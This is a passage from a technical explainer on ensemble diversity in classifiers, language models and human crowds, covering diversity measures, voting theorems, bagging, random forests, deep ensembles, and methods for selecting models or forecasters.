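| Average Q | −1 | 0.75 | 1 |
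| Coincident failure diversity | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Majority's error rate | 0% | 30% | 20% |

The middle pool is more diverse than the pool of identical voters by every measure, yet its majority vote is wrong more often. So more diversity doesn't always improve the vote, even when members are equally accurate.

### Ten measures and four experiments

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) tests how well ten measures track the benefit of voting. They include coincident failure diversity and the five pairwise statistics above, with kappa in a version for whole pools. Some of the ten duplicate each other. One, a variance of the votes, is the average disagreement times a constant that depends only on pool size, and kappa can be calculated from the average disagreement and the members' average accuracy.

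They ran four experiments and used *rank correlation*, which compares how two quantities order the pools and ignores the size of the differences. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation because some measures fall as diversity rises.

| Experiment | Pools | Rank correlation with the benefit of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated members, equally accurate, every pair equally dependent | up to 315 in each of six settings | 0.94 to 0.99 |
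| Every way that three members can each be right on 18 of 30 cases | 563 | 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Three classifiers of breast tumours, each using different measurements | 14,700 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| Nine classifiers trained on random samples or given random settings | 500 in each of six settings | 0.08 to 0.30 on average |

The first three rows are about the majority's gain over the best member, and the last is about the accuracy of the pool. In the first experiment, all ten measures correlated well with that gain because the simulation kept constant everything else that affects a vote. In the second, members were still equally accurate, but some pairs overlapped more than others, and the correlations fell to about one half for every measure except coincident failure diversity. With real classifiers, Kuncheva and Whitaker concluded that the measures had no useful predictive value.

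A pool from the second experiment shows how the connection weakens when some pairs share more errors than others. Its members are each right on 18 of 30 cases, and their errors have an average correlation of −0.06, slightly better than independence. The majority is right on only 17 cases. Two of the members are wrong together on eight cases, a heavy overlap that the average correlation hides, while the other two pairs share two and three errors. The three members are never all wrong on the same case, so the shared errors fall on 13 different cases, and the majority is wrong on each of them.

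On the tumour data, the correlation between double fault and the pool's gain over its best member even had the wrong sign. Pools with more shared failures gained slightly more (a correlation of 0.18), probably because less accurate members share more failures and also leave more room for improvement. In the last experiment, double fault had a correlation of −0.95 with the accuracy of the majority vote in one setting. Shipp and Kuncheva found a similar pattern when they compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers. Only double fault and a measure of how unevenly difficulty is spread over the cases tracked the majority vote reasonably well, which they attributed to both measures being indirectly connected to the pool's accuracy. A measure that tracks accuracy because it partly consists of the members' error rates is little help to someone who can already count the majority's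 errors.

### The same test on language models

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, repeated the test on language models, using every pool of three from 20 to 30 models. The questions came from MMLU Pro; TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; and MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several documents. For MuSiQue, the vote counted as right when at least two of the three models were right.

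| | MMLU Pro | TruthfulQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pools of three | 4,060 | 1,540 | 1,140 |
| Pools whose majority beat their best member | 9.95% | 4.68% | 0.61% |
| Rank correlation of disagreement with gain over the best member | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.59 |
| Same for double fault, holding best and average accuracy fixed | −0.40 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Same for double fault, holding all three accuracies fixed | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

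Pools that disagreed more gained less, which looks like evidence against diversity. The cause is mostly arithmetic. For any pair,

average error rate = double fault + ½ × disagreement

because a case on which one of two members is wrong adds half an error to their average. For the two doctors, 7.5 percent is 2 percent plus half of 11 percent. Disagreement therefore tends to be high when members are weak. Kim found an even closer connection for the share of cases on which at least one of two members is wrong. Its rank correlation with the members' average error was 0.97 or higher on all three tests.

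Because of this identity, a one-point rise in double fault always comes with a two-point fall in disagreement when average accuracy is fixed. The two measures therefore contain the same information for equally accurate pools, and there is little point in arguing over which is better.

With accuracy held fixed, double fault has the expected negative relationship with the gain, but this is also partly arithmetic, because the double-fault rates enter directly into the majority's error rate in a pool of three. The rest of the relationship depends on the test, and on MuSiQue it could be zero. When Kim tried to predict gains on questions not used to compute the measures, none of the five measures tested added much to predictions based on the three members' accuracies.

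To remove the advantage of hindsight, Kim also chose the best member on half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half. The vote then won in 16, 13 and 3 percent of pools. It usually lost, because the best member was the only one of the three who was right about three to four times as often, on average, as it was the only one who was wrong.

### Why no measure works for every vote

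The theorem of Wood and colleagues about 0/1 error rules out a correct formula for diversity based only on the members' answers. Suppose 60 percent of a pool's members answer yes and 40 percent answer no. Any rule for combining their answers must return yes or no. The table gives the average member's error minus the pool's error.

| Pool's answer | Gain if the truth is yes | Gain if the truth is no |
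|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| No | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The members' answers do not change from cell to cell, so neither does any measure of how much they differ. But the gain from combining them is positive or negative depending on the true answer.

Wood and colleagues connect their theorem to a formula that Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva published in 2010, which separates votes against the majority by whether the majority was right. For two possible answers,

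majority's error = average error − good diversity + bad diversity

where *good diversity* is the share of all votes that differ from a correct majority, and *bad diversity* is the share that differ from a wrong one. The three voters cast 30 votes on their ten items. If they share no errors, six of those votes oppose a correct majority, so the majority's error is 20 − 20 + 0 = 0 percent. If every error is shared by exactly two voters, three votes oppose a wrong majority, and the error is 20 − 0 + 10 = 30 percent. In the pool that was right on only 17 of 30 cases, good diversity is 11.1 percent and bad diversity is 14.4, which raises the error from 40 to 43.3 percent.

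The formula shows why the number of disagreements alone is a poor guide to the majority's error rate, but it can't be used to predict that rate instead. Calculating good and bad diversity requires knowing when the majority is right, which is already enough to calculate the error rate directly.

### Diversity alongside bias and variance

For losses such as squared error and log loss, diversity does have an exact place in the pool's expected loss. If the combiner matches the loss, as the mean does for squared error, Wood and colleagues proved that

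expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

For squared error, the bias term is the members' average squared bias, and diversity is the expected ambiguity. For the two forecasters who each run 3 degrees too warm, the bias term is 9 and the average variance is 16. Diversity is 8 if their errors are otherwise independent and 4 if those errors have a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting diversity from the sum of the other two terms gives the expected squared errors of 17 and 21 found earlier.

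When every member comes from the same procedure, such as one type of network trained on different samples, they have the same systematic error. Diversity then offsets only variance and can't exceed it. Members of different kinds can also offset each other's biases. If one forecaster's predictions average 3 degrees too warm and the other's 3 degrees too cold, the average squared bias is still 9, but diversity rises to 17 and the expected squared error falls to 8.

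Diversity is subtracted from the loss, but maximising it works only if the other terms stay fixed. Wood and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, measuring diversity with log loss and the gain from pooling with 0/1 error. When they changed only the number of members, diversity explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the gain. When they kept ten decision trees and changed how deep each tree could grow, it explained about 59 percent, because depth also changes the trees' bias and variance. In another comparison, pools of small neural networks were more diverse than pools of large ones but performed worse.

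These results also help to explain the four experiments of Kuncheva and Whitaker. Diversity predicted the gain from combining almost perfectly in simulations that fixed accuracy and kept the pairs of classifiers alike, but poorly for real classifiers, which varied in both respects.

### Comparing disagreement with error

A useful measure for voting therefore has to relate disagreement to how often members are wrong. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, used the *disagreement-error ratio*:

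disagreement-error ratio = disagreement rate ÷ average error rate

The disagreement rate is the chance that two members drawn at random give different answers, where the same member can be drawn twice. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The quantity to predict is the *improvement rate*, the share of the average member's error that the majority vote removes. If members err 20 percent of the time on average and the majority errs 15 percent, the improvement rate is 25 percent.

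When there are two possible answers, the ratio is twice the chance that a randomly drawn member is right on a case that another randomly drawn member got wrong. A ratio above 1 means that this chance is more than half.

The theorem requires a condition called *competence*. Let W be the share of members who are wrong on a case. A pool is competent if, for every t from 0 to one half, W lies between t and one half at least as often as it lies between one half and 1 − t (a tie falls in the second range). Roughly, slight majorities must be right at least as often as they are wrong, and the same must hold as larger majorities are included. This is close to the premise of the competence-sensitive jury theorem.

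Theisen and colleagues proved that the majority vote of a competent pool is never worse than its average member, and that for K possible answers

ratio ≥ improvement rate ≥ [2(K − 1) × ratio − (3K − 4)] / K

With only two possible answers, the lower limit is the ratio minus 1. The upper limit holds even without assuming competence. A member can be wrong where the most common answer is right only if it differs from that answer, and on average members differ from the most common answer no more often than they differ from each other.

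The three-voter example shows what happens when the condition fails.

| | No error shared | Every error shared by exactly two |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between different voters | 40% | 20% |
| Disagreement, drawing with replacement | 26.7% | 13.3% |
| Ratio to the 20% average error | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Improvement rate the theorem allows, if the pool is competent | 33% to 100% | 0% to 67% |
| Actual improvement rate | 100% | −50% |
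| Competent? | yes | no |

In the second pool, two thirds of the voters are wrong on each of three items, and no item has exactly one third of them wrong, so the competence condition fails and voting reduces accuracy. The ratio alone would not have shown this.

Drawing with replacement matters in small pools. In a pool of three, the second draw picks the same voter as the first one time in three. Three independent voters who are each wrong 20 percent of the time have a ratio of 1.07 with replacement and 1.6 without it. With a ratio of 1.6, the theorem would imply an improvement of at least 60 percent, but the error actually falls from 20 percent to 10.4 percent, an improvement of 48 percent.

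Theisen and colleagues tested pools of image, text and tree classifiers on data not used in training, and found that competence held. They then varied the size of the classifiers in eight settings. The correlation between the ratio and the improvement rate was at least 0.96 in six settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both of which used data about thyroid disease. The relation was nearly a straight line, as the theorem suggests, but not always the theorem's line. On the same data, random forests (pools of decision trees that each see random parts of the data) followed a different line from pools of another type of classifier.

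The lower limit is also often too weak to use. With ten possible answers, it is below zero until the ratio passes 1.44. The ratio is most useful for spotting pools that have little to gain from voting. A ratio of 0.2, for example, means that voting can remove at most 20 percent of the average error.

Such pools are common among large neural networks. Pools of networks large enough to fit their training data without error had much lower ratios, and every pool of image classifiers with a ratio below 1 consisted of such networks. Twenty-five copies of the language model BERT, trained from different starting points and then adapted to seven text tasks, had ratios below 1 on every task and gained little from voting. On one image task and one film-review task, pools of networks that didn't fit their training data perfectly had ratios above 1 and gained much more. Random forests kept a high ratio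 even at full size, because a tree stops growing once it classifies all its training cases correctly.

Like the ambiguity decomposition, the theorem compares the group with its average member. The expert who is right 90 percent of the time and the two colleagues who are right 60 percent of the time have a ratio of 0.98, and their majority removes 31 percent of the average error but is still wrong about twice as often as the expert. The choice of benchmark makes little difference for copies of one model, which are about equally accurate, but it matters in pools that mix strong and weak members.

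### Predicting shared mistakes from ordinary text

All the measures above except ambiguity need either cases with known answers or a separate estimate of accuracy. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared mistakes from text that has no right answer. They collected repeated responses from 38 language models to 100 open-ended prompts and estimated how differently two models write by compressing their responses with a standard program.

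If two texts have much in common, a compressor needs little extra space to store the second after the first. Suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 700 bytes together. Their *compression distance* is (700 − 400)/500, or 0.6. The distance is about 0 for identical texts and about 1 for texts with nothing in common.

The raw distance also reflects length and the mix of characters. These differences were misleading, since models with a larger raw distance shared slightly more mistakes. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every response, computed the distance again, and kept only the part of the original distance that the shuffled one did not predict. This remainder reflects how the models order and structure their text.

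One study compared how differently two models write with how often they chose the same wrong answer, after correcting for chance, on ten tests, including TruthfulQA, MMLU Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. It controlled for the models' accuracy and how far their responses differed in meaning. The resulting rank correlation, a *partial correlation*, averaged −0.216, with a 95 percent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten tests, so models that wrote more differently tended to share fewer wrong answers.

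The effect is modest. It was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten tests when each was taken separately. Stronger methods of measuring meaning weakened the average effect to between −0.11 and −0.13, and some other compressors also weakened it. The effect was larger, from −0.25 to −0.34, for versions that removed each model's general tendencies and kept only what was specific to the pair. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing.

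In a more practical test, Tieman and Markou used the measure to pick the 200 most diverse of all 501,942 possible pools of five, and compared them with pools of equally accurate models. A pool gave an answer only if at least three members agreed.

| Per 100 questions | Chosen for diversity | Equally accurate pools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No answer | 16.2 | 15.7 |

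The diverse pools gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers, but their share of right answers rose by less than one percentage point. When Tieman and Markou required four members to agree, the diverse pools mostly answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered. The comparison holds accuracy fixed, so it doesn't show whether such pools beat their best single model. It does suggest a way to choose between equally accurate models before collecting labelled cases.

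### Matching the measure to the question

Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q because it is easy to compute and equals zero under independence. The error correlation is a better default for a pair of members. It also equals zero under independence, but it is more stable than Q when members rarely err, and the formula for double fault uses it directly. For a whole pool, the choice depends on what someone wants to know.

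| Question | Measure | Right answers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Do two members tend to err on the same cases? | Error correlation, or kappa | Yes |
| What share of one member's mistakes would a second member also make? | Double fault divided by the first member's error rate | Yes |
| How much does averaging estimates gain over the average member? | Ambiguity | No |
| How much can a majority vote gain over the average member? | Disagreement-error ratio, after checking competence | Yes |
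| Does the vote beat the best member? | None of these; count both sets of errors on new cases | Yes |
| Which equally accurate language models are likely to share fewer wrong answers? | Compression distance, corrected for length and characters | No, but it is a weak guide |

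## Selecting and training members: accuracy against difference

Someone who can measure members' errors still has to decide whom to include. The simplest case is a choice between using one forecaster alone and averaging that forecaster's predictions equally with a candidate's. If the candidate is as accurate as the forecaster, the average can't be worse than the forecaster alone. A less accurate candidate may still help if the two forecasters' errors differ enough.

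### When a worse member helps

Suppose both are unbiased. The forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the candidate's have a standard deviation of k, and the correlation between them is r. The variance of the average's error is

(1 + k² + 2rk) / 4

The forecaster alone has a variance of 1, so the average is better when

k² + 2rk < 3

If the candidate is 1.5 times as noisy, the condition becomes 2.25 + 3r < 3, so the candidate helps only if r is below 0.25. The table shows the noisiest candidate worth adding at other correlations.

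| Error correlation r | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest useful k | 2.30 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1 |

Diebold and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.80 between the errors in economists' growth forecasts. At that level, if a second economist's typical error is more than about 11 percent larger than the first's, the average of their forecasts is less accurate than the first economist's forecast alone.

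These limits apply to equal weights. Any candidate with rk below 1 improves the forecast if its weight is small enough. For k = 1.5, that means any correlation below about 0.67.

The condition has the same form when predictors are biased, but average squared errors replace the variances, and the average product of the two errors replaces the covariance rk. The forecaster who runs 3 degrees too warm with a standard deviation of 4 degrees has an average squared error of 25. A candidate who also runs 3 degrees too warm, with a standard deviation of 7 degrees, has an average squared error of 58. If their errors are otherwise independent, averaging the two forecasts gives an average squared error of 25.25, slightly worse than the forecaster alone. If the same candidate ran 3 degrees too cold, the average squared error of the combined forecast would be 16.25.

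With n members already in the pool, let V be the error variance of their mean, c² the candidate's error variance, and g the average covariance between the candidate's error and each member's. Adding the candidate helps when

c² + 2ng < (2n + 1) × V

Ten forecasters with error variances of 1 and correlations of 0.3 have V = 0.37, so the right-hand side of the condition is 7.77. A candidate whose errors also correlate at 0.3 with everyone's helps only if the standard deviation of those errors is below 1.10, but this limit rises to 2.79 if the errors are uncorrelated with the group's. Davis-Stober and colleagues advised adding the person who differs most from the crowd, and the condition limits how inaccurate that person can be before adding them stops helping.

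### Making members differ: bagging and random forests

Machine-learning engineers can train members to be different instead of waiting for a suitable candidate. The classic methods were built around decision trees, which classify a case by applying a series of tests, such as whether income is above some threshold. Trees are unstable in that changing a few training cases may change the first test and, with it, everything below.

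*Bagging*, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, exploits this instability. From 1,000 training cases, the program draws 1,000 at random with replacement for each tree. Some cases are drawn several times, so each tree learns from only about 632 different ones. Each tree is a little worse than one trained on all the data, but the trees err in different places, and voting removes part of the error. Breiman found that bagging does not improve predictors that barely change from one sample to the next.

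Bagged trees still resemble each other, because nearly all of them will split first on a strongly informative feature. Breiman's *random forests* (2001) therefore consider only a small random subset of the features at each split. This further reduces the accuracy of the individual trees but usually improves that of the forest.

Breiman proved a bound that shows the exchange. For two possible answers, let the *strength* s be the trees' average accuracy minus their average error rate, and let c be the average correlation between two trees' errors. The error rate of a very large forest is then at most

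c × (1 − s²) / s²

The proof scores a tree +1 on each case it gets right and −1 on each it gets wrong. If its average score is s, the variance of its score is 1 − s². Averaging the scores of very many trees leaves a fraction c of that variance, as averaging correlated forecasts does. The forest is wrong only when the trees' average score on a case is zero or less, which is at least s below its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most the variance divided by s², so the forest's error rate is at most c(1 − s²)/s².

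| Trees' accuracy | Strength s | Error correlation c | Bound on the forest's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 53% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 105% |

Giving up five points of accuracy to cut the correlation from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the bound, but giving up ten points to cut it only to 0.2 raises the bound past 100 percent, where it no longer limits the error rate. Breiman also used the simpler ratio c/s², which Theisen and colleagues describe as more intuitive but weaker.

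Breiman's bound is a guide to the direction of the trade-off between accuracy and difference, but a poor estimate of the error itself. In the hidden-factor example, members who each erred 20 percent of the time had an ordinary error correlation of about 0.16. An unlimited crowd of them was wrong on 6.2 percent of questions, while the bound guarantees only that the error is less than about 28 percent.

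### Paying networks to disagree

Random sampling produces difference as a by-product. *Negative correlation learning*, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed in 1999, rewards it directly. The networks train together, and each one's loss is

(distance from the truth)² − λ × (distance from the networks' mean)²

where λ sets the size of the reward. Averaged over the networks, this is the average squared error minus λ times the ambiguity. With λ = 0, every network trains for itself. With λ = 1, the ambiguity decomposition makes the average loss equal to the squared error of the mean, so the networks train as if they were parts of a single large one.

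The danger is easiest to see at λ = 1. If the truth is 100, three networks that answer 0, 100 and 200 have the same loss as three that all answer 100, because both sets average 100. Training therefore doesn't favor accurate networks over wildly inaccurate ones whose errors happen to cancel on the training data, and those errors may not cancel on new data. Above λ = 1, the loss can fall without limit as the answers move apart. Jeffares and colleagues (2023) named this failure "learner collusion" in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* and found it even in networks that predict quantities, the task the method was designed for.

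### Why large networks gain little from trained diversity

Practitioners now mostly ignore these methods. A *deep ensemble* is a few copies of the same neural network, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Training near-duplicates seems wasteful, and many researchers have tried to make the copies more diverse.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether this works by training 574 ensembles of three or four networks to classify images. They used four training rules that reward or penalise differences between members' predictions by an adjustable amount.

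| | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding difference | helped 73% of 86 ensembles | hurt 61% of 134, and made no clear difference to another 29% |
| Penalising difference | hurt 56% of 82 ensembles, helped 4% | left 74% of 149 as good or better |

Rewarding difference between members helped ensembles of small networks, as it had with trees, but hurt ensembles of large ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, an ordinary ensemble of three medium-sized networks classified 71.49 percent of the test images correctly. A moderate reward for difference lowered this to 71.10 percent and a strong one to 70.16 percent, while a mild penalty for difference left it almost unchanged at 71.37 percent.

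Abe and colleagues attribute the reversal to large networks often being right and confident already. Suppose four networks each give the correct category a probability of 99 percent. They can't become more diverse without at least one becoming less sure of the right answer. If one drops to 60 percent, the average falls to 89 percent. Diversity, measured as the members' average log loss minus the pool's, rises from 0 to 0.02, but the pool's log loss also rises, from 0.01 to 0.11. Predictions of quantities have no such ceiling, because one member can be too high where another is too low.

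Differences between members would help if training could confine them to the cases the members get wrong, but the training rule can't identify those cases in advance. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the reward for difference had spread the members' predictions most, and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. The same was true of small networks, but they make more mistakes and fewer confident predictions, so spreading out their predictions does less harm.

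Two further results support the explanation. Rewarding difference did help large networks that predicted quantities instead of categories, and it did less harm to large classifiers that had been trained not to be too confident. It is less clear why penalising difference is harmless. Abe and colleagues hypothesise that the penalty imitates the steadying effect of a larger network.

### Free difference and its price

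Rewarding difference during training reduces accuracy, but a builder can get difference without that loss by mixing networks of different designs that are about equally good. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,477 mixed ensembles of four from 304 trained networks and compared them with 25 ensembles of four copies of one design. When the members' average performance was the same, the mixed ensembles were usually slightly better.

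But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions even when their designs differed. Weak networks of different designs disagreed much more, so choosing members for their disagreement would have selected weak ones.

The pattern depends on the size of the members. When Abe and colleagues made the members of an ensemble gradually larger, the ensemble kept improving. At first this was because the members became more diverse, but beyond a certain size it was because they became more accurate, while their diversity shrank. In a simple type of classifier, this change came when members were just large enough to fit their training data without error. The shrinking diversity of large members agrees with the low disagreement-error ratios that Theisen and colleagues found for large networks. Random forests never reached that point, and the best forest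 was the most diverse one, made of the deepest trees.

A builder may then ask whether to train an ensemble at all or to put the same effort into one larger network. People had claimed that the diversity of an ensemble's members gives it two advantages beyond accuracy: better estimates of its own uncertainty and greater robustness to unfamiliar data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined both claims.

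The test of the claim about uncertainty rests on an identity. Measure a prediction's uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of its squared probabilities. Then

ensemble's uncertainty = average member's uncertainty + diversity

where diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the categories. If one network gives two categories 90 and 10 percent and another gives them 50 and 50, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The pooled prediction of 70 and 30 percent has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference of 0.08 is the diversity.

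Ensembles show more diversity on unfamiliar images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which the average member was equally unsure, the diversity differed by a few percentage points at most. The extra diversity followed from the members' own uncertainty and was not a separate sign that an image was unfamiliar. Ensembles also performed as well on unfamiliar images as one would predict for a single network that performed equally well on familiar ones.

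They also compared an ensemble of four copies of one network with a single wider network. The two performed nearly identically, and both improved over one copy on largely the same images. An ensemble is a convenient way to do better than its members, but for these image classifiers a larger network could give the same benefits.

### Choosing from a ready-made set

Most people who combine language models can't train them and must choose from existing models. The experiments on image classifiers don't settle how to choose, since models from different companies differ in their training data and methods as well as their starting points. Aitchison and colleagues got gains from mixing forecasting models, which suggests that differences between models still have some value.

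Turkmen and colleagues gave an explicit procedure for choosing which models to combine. The builder can query only k of m available models on each true-or-false question and wants the set with the lowest error. They proved that if the models err independently and the builder combines their answers in the best possible way, the k most accurate models are the best set. With answers combined that way, another set can have lower error only if the models' errors are dependent.

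The procedure measures what a model adds in terms of *mutual information*, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A question that is equally likely to be true or false carries one bit of uncertainty before any model answers. An answer from a model that is right 80 percent of the time removes about 0.28 of that bit.

1. Ask every model a set of questions with known answers.
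2. Choose the model whose answers carry the most information about the truth.
3. For each remaining model, estimate how much its answers would add to what the chosen models' answers already reveal. Choose the model that adds most.
4. Repeat the third step until there are k models.

The builder combines the chosen models' answers by looking up which true label was more common in the labelled set for that exact pattern of answers.

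Turkmen and colleagues showed that, if the models err equally often and in the same patterns on true and false statements, the added information has three parts:

added information = the candidate's own information − what its answers share with the chosen models' answers + what its errors share with the chosen models' errors

The plus sign is needed even though overlapping errors are bad for a pool, as the following example shows. The pool contains one model, which errs 20 percent of the time, and there are four candidates to add. All figures except the error rates are in bits.

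| Candidate | Own information | Shared answers | Shared errors | Added information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs 20% of the time, on the same questions | 0.278 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Errs 20%, with an error correlation of 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.366 | 0.153 | 0.065 |
| Errs 36%, independently | 0.057 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Errs 20%, independently | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.182 |

Two accurate models give the same answers mostly because both are right, so subtracting everything their answers share penalises them for their accuracy. Adding back the overlap that comes from shared errors corrects this. A rule without this correction, such as one common feature-selection method in machine learning, would score the correlated but accurate candidate at −0.088 and rank it below the weak one, whereas the full calculation ranks it above.

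That happened in the tests on medical true-or-false statements, where the uncorrected rule chose as its third member GPT-4.1-nano, which was right 66.8 percent of the time. The full procedure chose Qwen3-235B, which was right 77.4 percent of the time and came from a different company than the two OpenAI models already in the pool. The first four models chosen by accuracy alone were all from OpenAI, and their errors overlapped heavily.

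| | Medical statements, five models | General knowledge, four models | General knowledge, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate models | 17.0% | 15.0% | 14.9% |
| Turkmen and colleagues' procedure | 16.3% | 14.4% | 14.1% |

The figures are error rates on questions held back from the selection. The best single model was wrong on only about 17 percent of the medical statements and 15 percent of the general ones. The five models chosen by the procedure lowered these rates by less than one percentage point, and the five most accurate models did roughly no better than the single model. The five-model result is also the procedure's best across all pool sizes on that test, so a user who had to fix the size beforehand might do slightly worse.

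Adding more models eventually raised the error. With all 13, it reached 17.1 percent on the general-knowledge statements, worse than the best model alone. This was largely because the lookup had too few examples to learn from. Thirteen models can produce 8,192 patterns of answers, but there were only 8,000 labelled statements, so many patterns appeared rarely or never. A majority vote avoids this problem, but it gives weak models the same weight as strong ones.

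### Small crowds of proven people

The best-known proposal for selecting human judges is the *select crowd*. Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, in *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), ranked judges by some sign of ability, such as accuracy on several recent questions, and averaged the judgments of only the best few. They tested the idea in simulations and on 90 existing data sets, and recommended averaging the top five as a rule of thumb. A select crowd is a compromise between trusting the best member, who may be misidentified, and averaging everyone, including the people with the worst records.

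A made-up example shows when the compromise helps. Of forty judges, ten are skilled, with an error variance of 1, and thirty are weak, with an error variance of 4. Each judge's error has an individual part and a common part, which pushes all judges the same way. The skilled judges' common part has a variance of 0.36. In one version, the weak judges have the same common part and are worse only because their individual parts vary more. In the other, their common part is twice as large, as it might be if they all relied on the same outdated rule.

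| Error variance of the average | Weak judges noisier individually | Weak judges share more error |
|---|---|---|
| One skilled judge | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five skilled judges | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ten skilled judges | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| All forty judges | 0.43 | 1.15 |
| Five judges, two of whom turn out to be weak | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| One judge, with a 40% chance of being weak | 2.20 | 2.20 |

If the weak judges are merely noisy, leaving them out barely improves accuracy, because averaging forty people already removes most individual noise. Selection helps when the weaker judges share an error that averaging can't remove. The last two rows show why selecting five people works better than picking one expert, since the same unreliable method of identifying skill reduces accuracy far less when it chooses five people than when it chooses one.

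In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, Soll describes a study of the Philadelphia Fed's survey of economists. When the researchers ranked forecasters by their accuracy over the previous five quarters, the average of the ten best beat that of the whole panel, and adding more forecasters lowered accuracy. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* reports a similar finding by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2014) from fantasy soccer, a game in which people pick teams of real players. Performance fell as they added more participants to the crowd, though having more than one expert still helped. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that in forecasting contests, small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds, whether they traded in a prediction market or simply stated probabilities.

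Ranking people by their individual records ignores how their errors overlap. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen instead scored each judge by how much the crowd's accuracy dropped without that judge, and kept only the judges whose removal lowered it. With 1,233 judges forecasting almost 200 current events, this method beat both the plain average and an average weighted by individual accuracy.

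Olsson and Loveday (2015), in *A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods*, compared rules for selecting small crowds, using American and euro-zone surveys of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2013. They formed 30 test series from different combinations of region, period, forecast horizon and quantity (growth, inflation or unemployment). The whole crowds had 20 to 58 people. Each rule selected a crowd using past forecasts, and they measured the squared error of that crowd's next forecasts relative to the whole crowd's.

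| Rule for choosing the crowd | Average size | Squared error relative to the whole crowd | Series in which it beat the whole crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual records over the last four quarters | 2.6 | 0.84 | 87% |
| Best individual records over the whole past | 2.8 | 1.01 | 73% |
| Everyone whose absence would hurt the crowd | 20.3 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Start with everyone and repeatedly drop whoever's removal helps most | 10.3 | 0.74 | 90% |

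Dropping people one at a time did best. Like the procedure for language models, it evaluates each person against the others still in the crowd and repeats this after every change. Weighting people by their contribution did worse than weighting them equally, and one version was 22 percent worse than the whole crowd.

The advantage of 0.74 over 0.84 may not be reliable, because Olsson and Loveday compared ten rules on the same 30 series, many of which overlap, and the results varied widely from one series to another. The two rules based on contribution used only the previous quarter as their record. From one quarter, you can tell which side of the truth each person was on, but not how two people's errors correlate. For forecasts of the next calendar year, a real user would have to rely on older records, because last quarter's errors aren't known until long after the next forecast is due. Ranking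 economists on their whole past record gave no gain, which suggests that their skill changes or that the record is noisy.

Changing how people think can also add difference. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* formed crowds of up to 48 people who had been told either to answer analytically or to follow their intuition. Crowds drawn half from each group benefited from the mixture. People rarely choose varied groups on their own. In an experiment that Soll describes, participants who saw only the fields of expertise of four consultants preferred a varied group, while those who saw only the consultants' predictions put more trust in groups that agreed.

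### Does diversity trump ability?

The strongest claim for difference comes from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*, which is about searching for a good solution rather than predicting. In its model, one person improves a solution until stuck, the next person continues from there, and the group stops only when everyone is stuck.

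Suppose a problem has four possible solutions, worth 100, 90, 60 and 30 points, and a search is equally likely to start from any of them. The table shows where three people end up from each start.

| Start | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| 60 | 90 | 90 | 60 |
| 30 | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| Average | 92.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 |

Ann and Ben are the two best searchers individually, but both get stuck at 90, so together they average 92.5, no better than Ann alone. Cal is the worst searcher individually but the best partner for Ann. Together they always reach 100, because Ann gets to 90 and Cal can continue from there.

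Hong and Page's theorem generalises this. It assumes that everyone agrees on what each solution is worth, that nobody finds the best solution from every start, that somebody can improve on any other solution, and that one type of searcher is better on average than all others. Then, if the population is large enough, a randomly drawn group of some size outperforms an equally large group of the individually best searchers. The proof has two steps. A large enough random group almost certainly includes every type, so it can keep improving until it reaches the best solution. A still larger population contains enough copies of the best type to fill the whole expert group, and these copies all get stuck in the same places.

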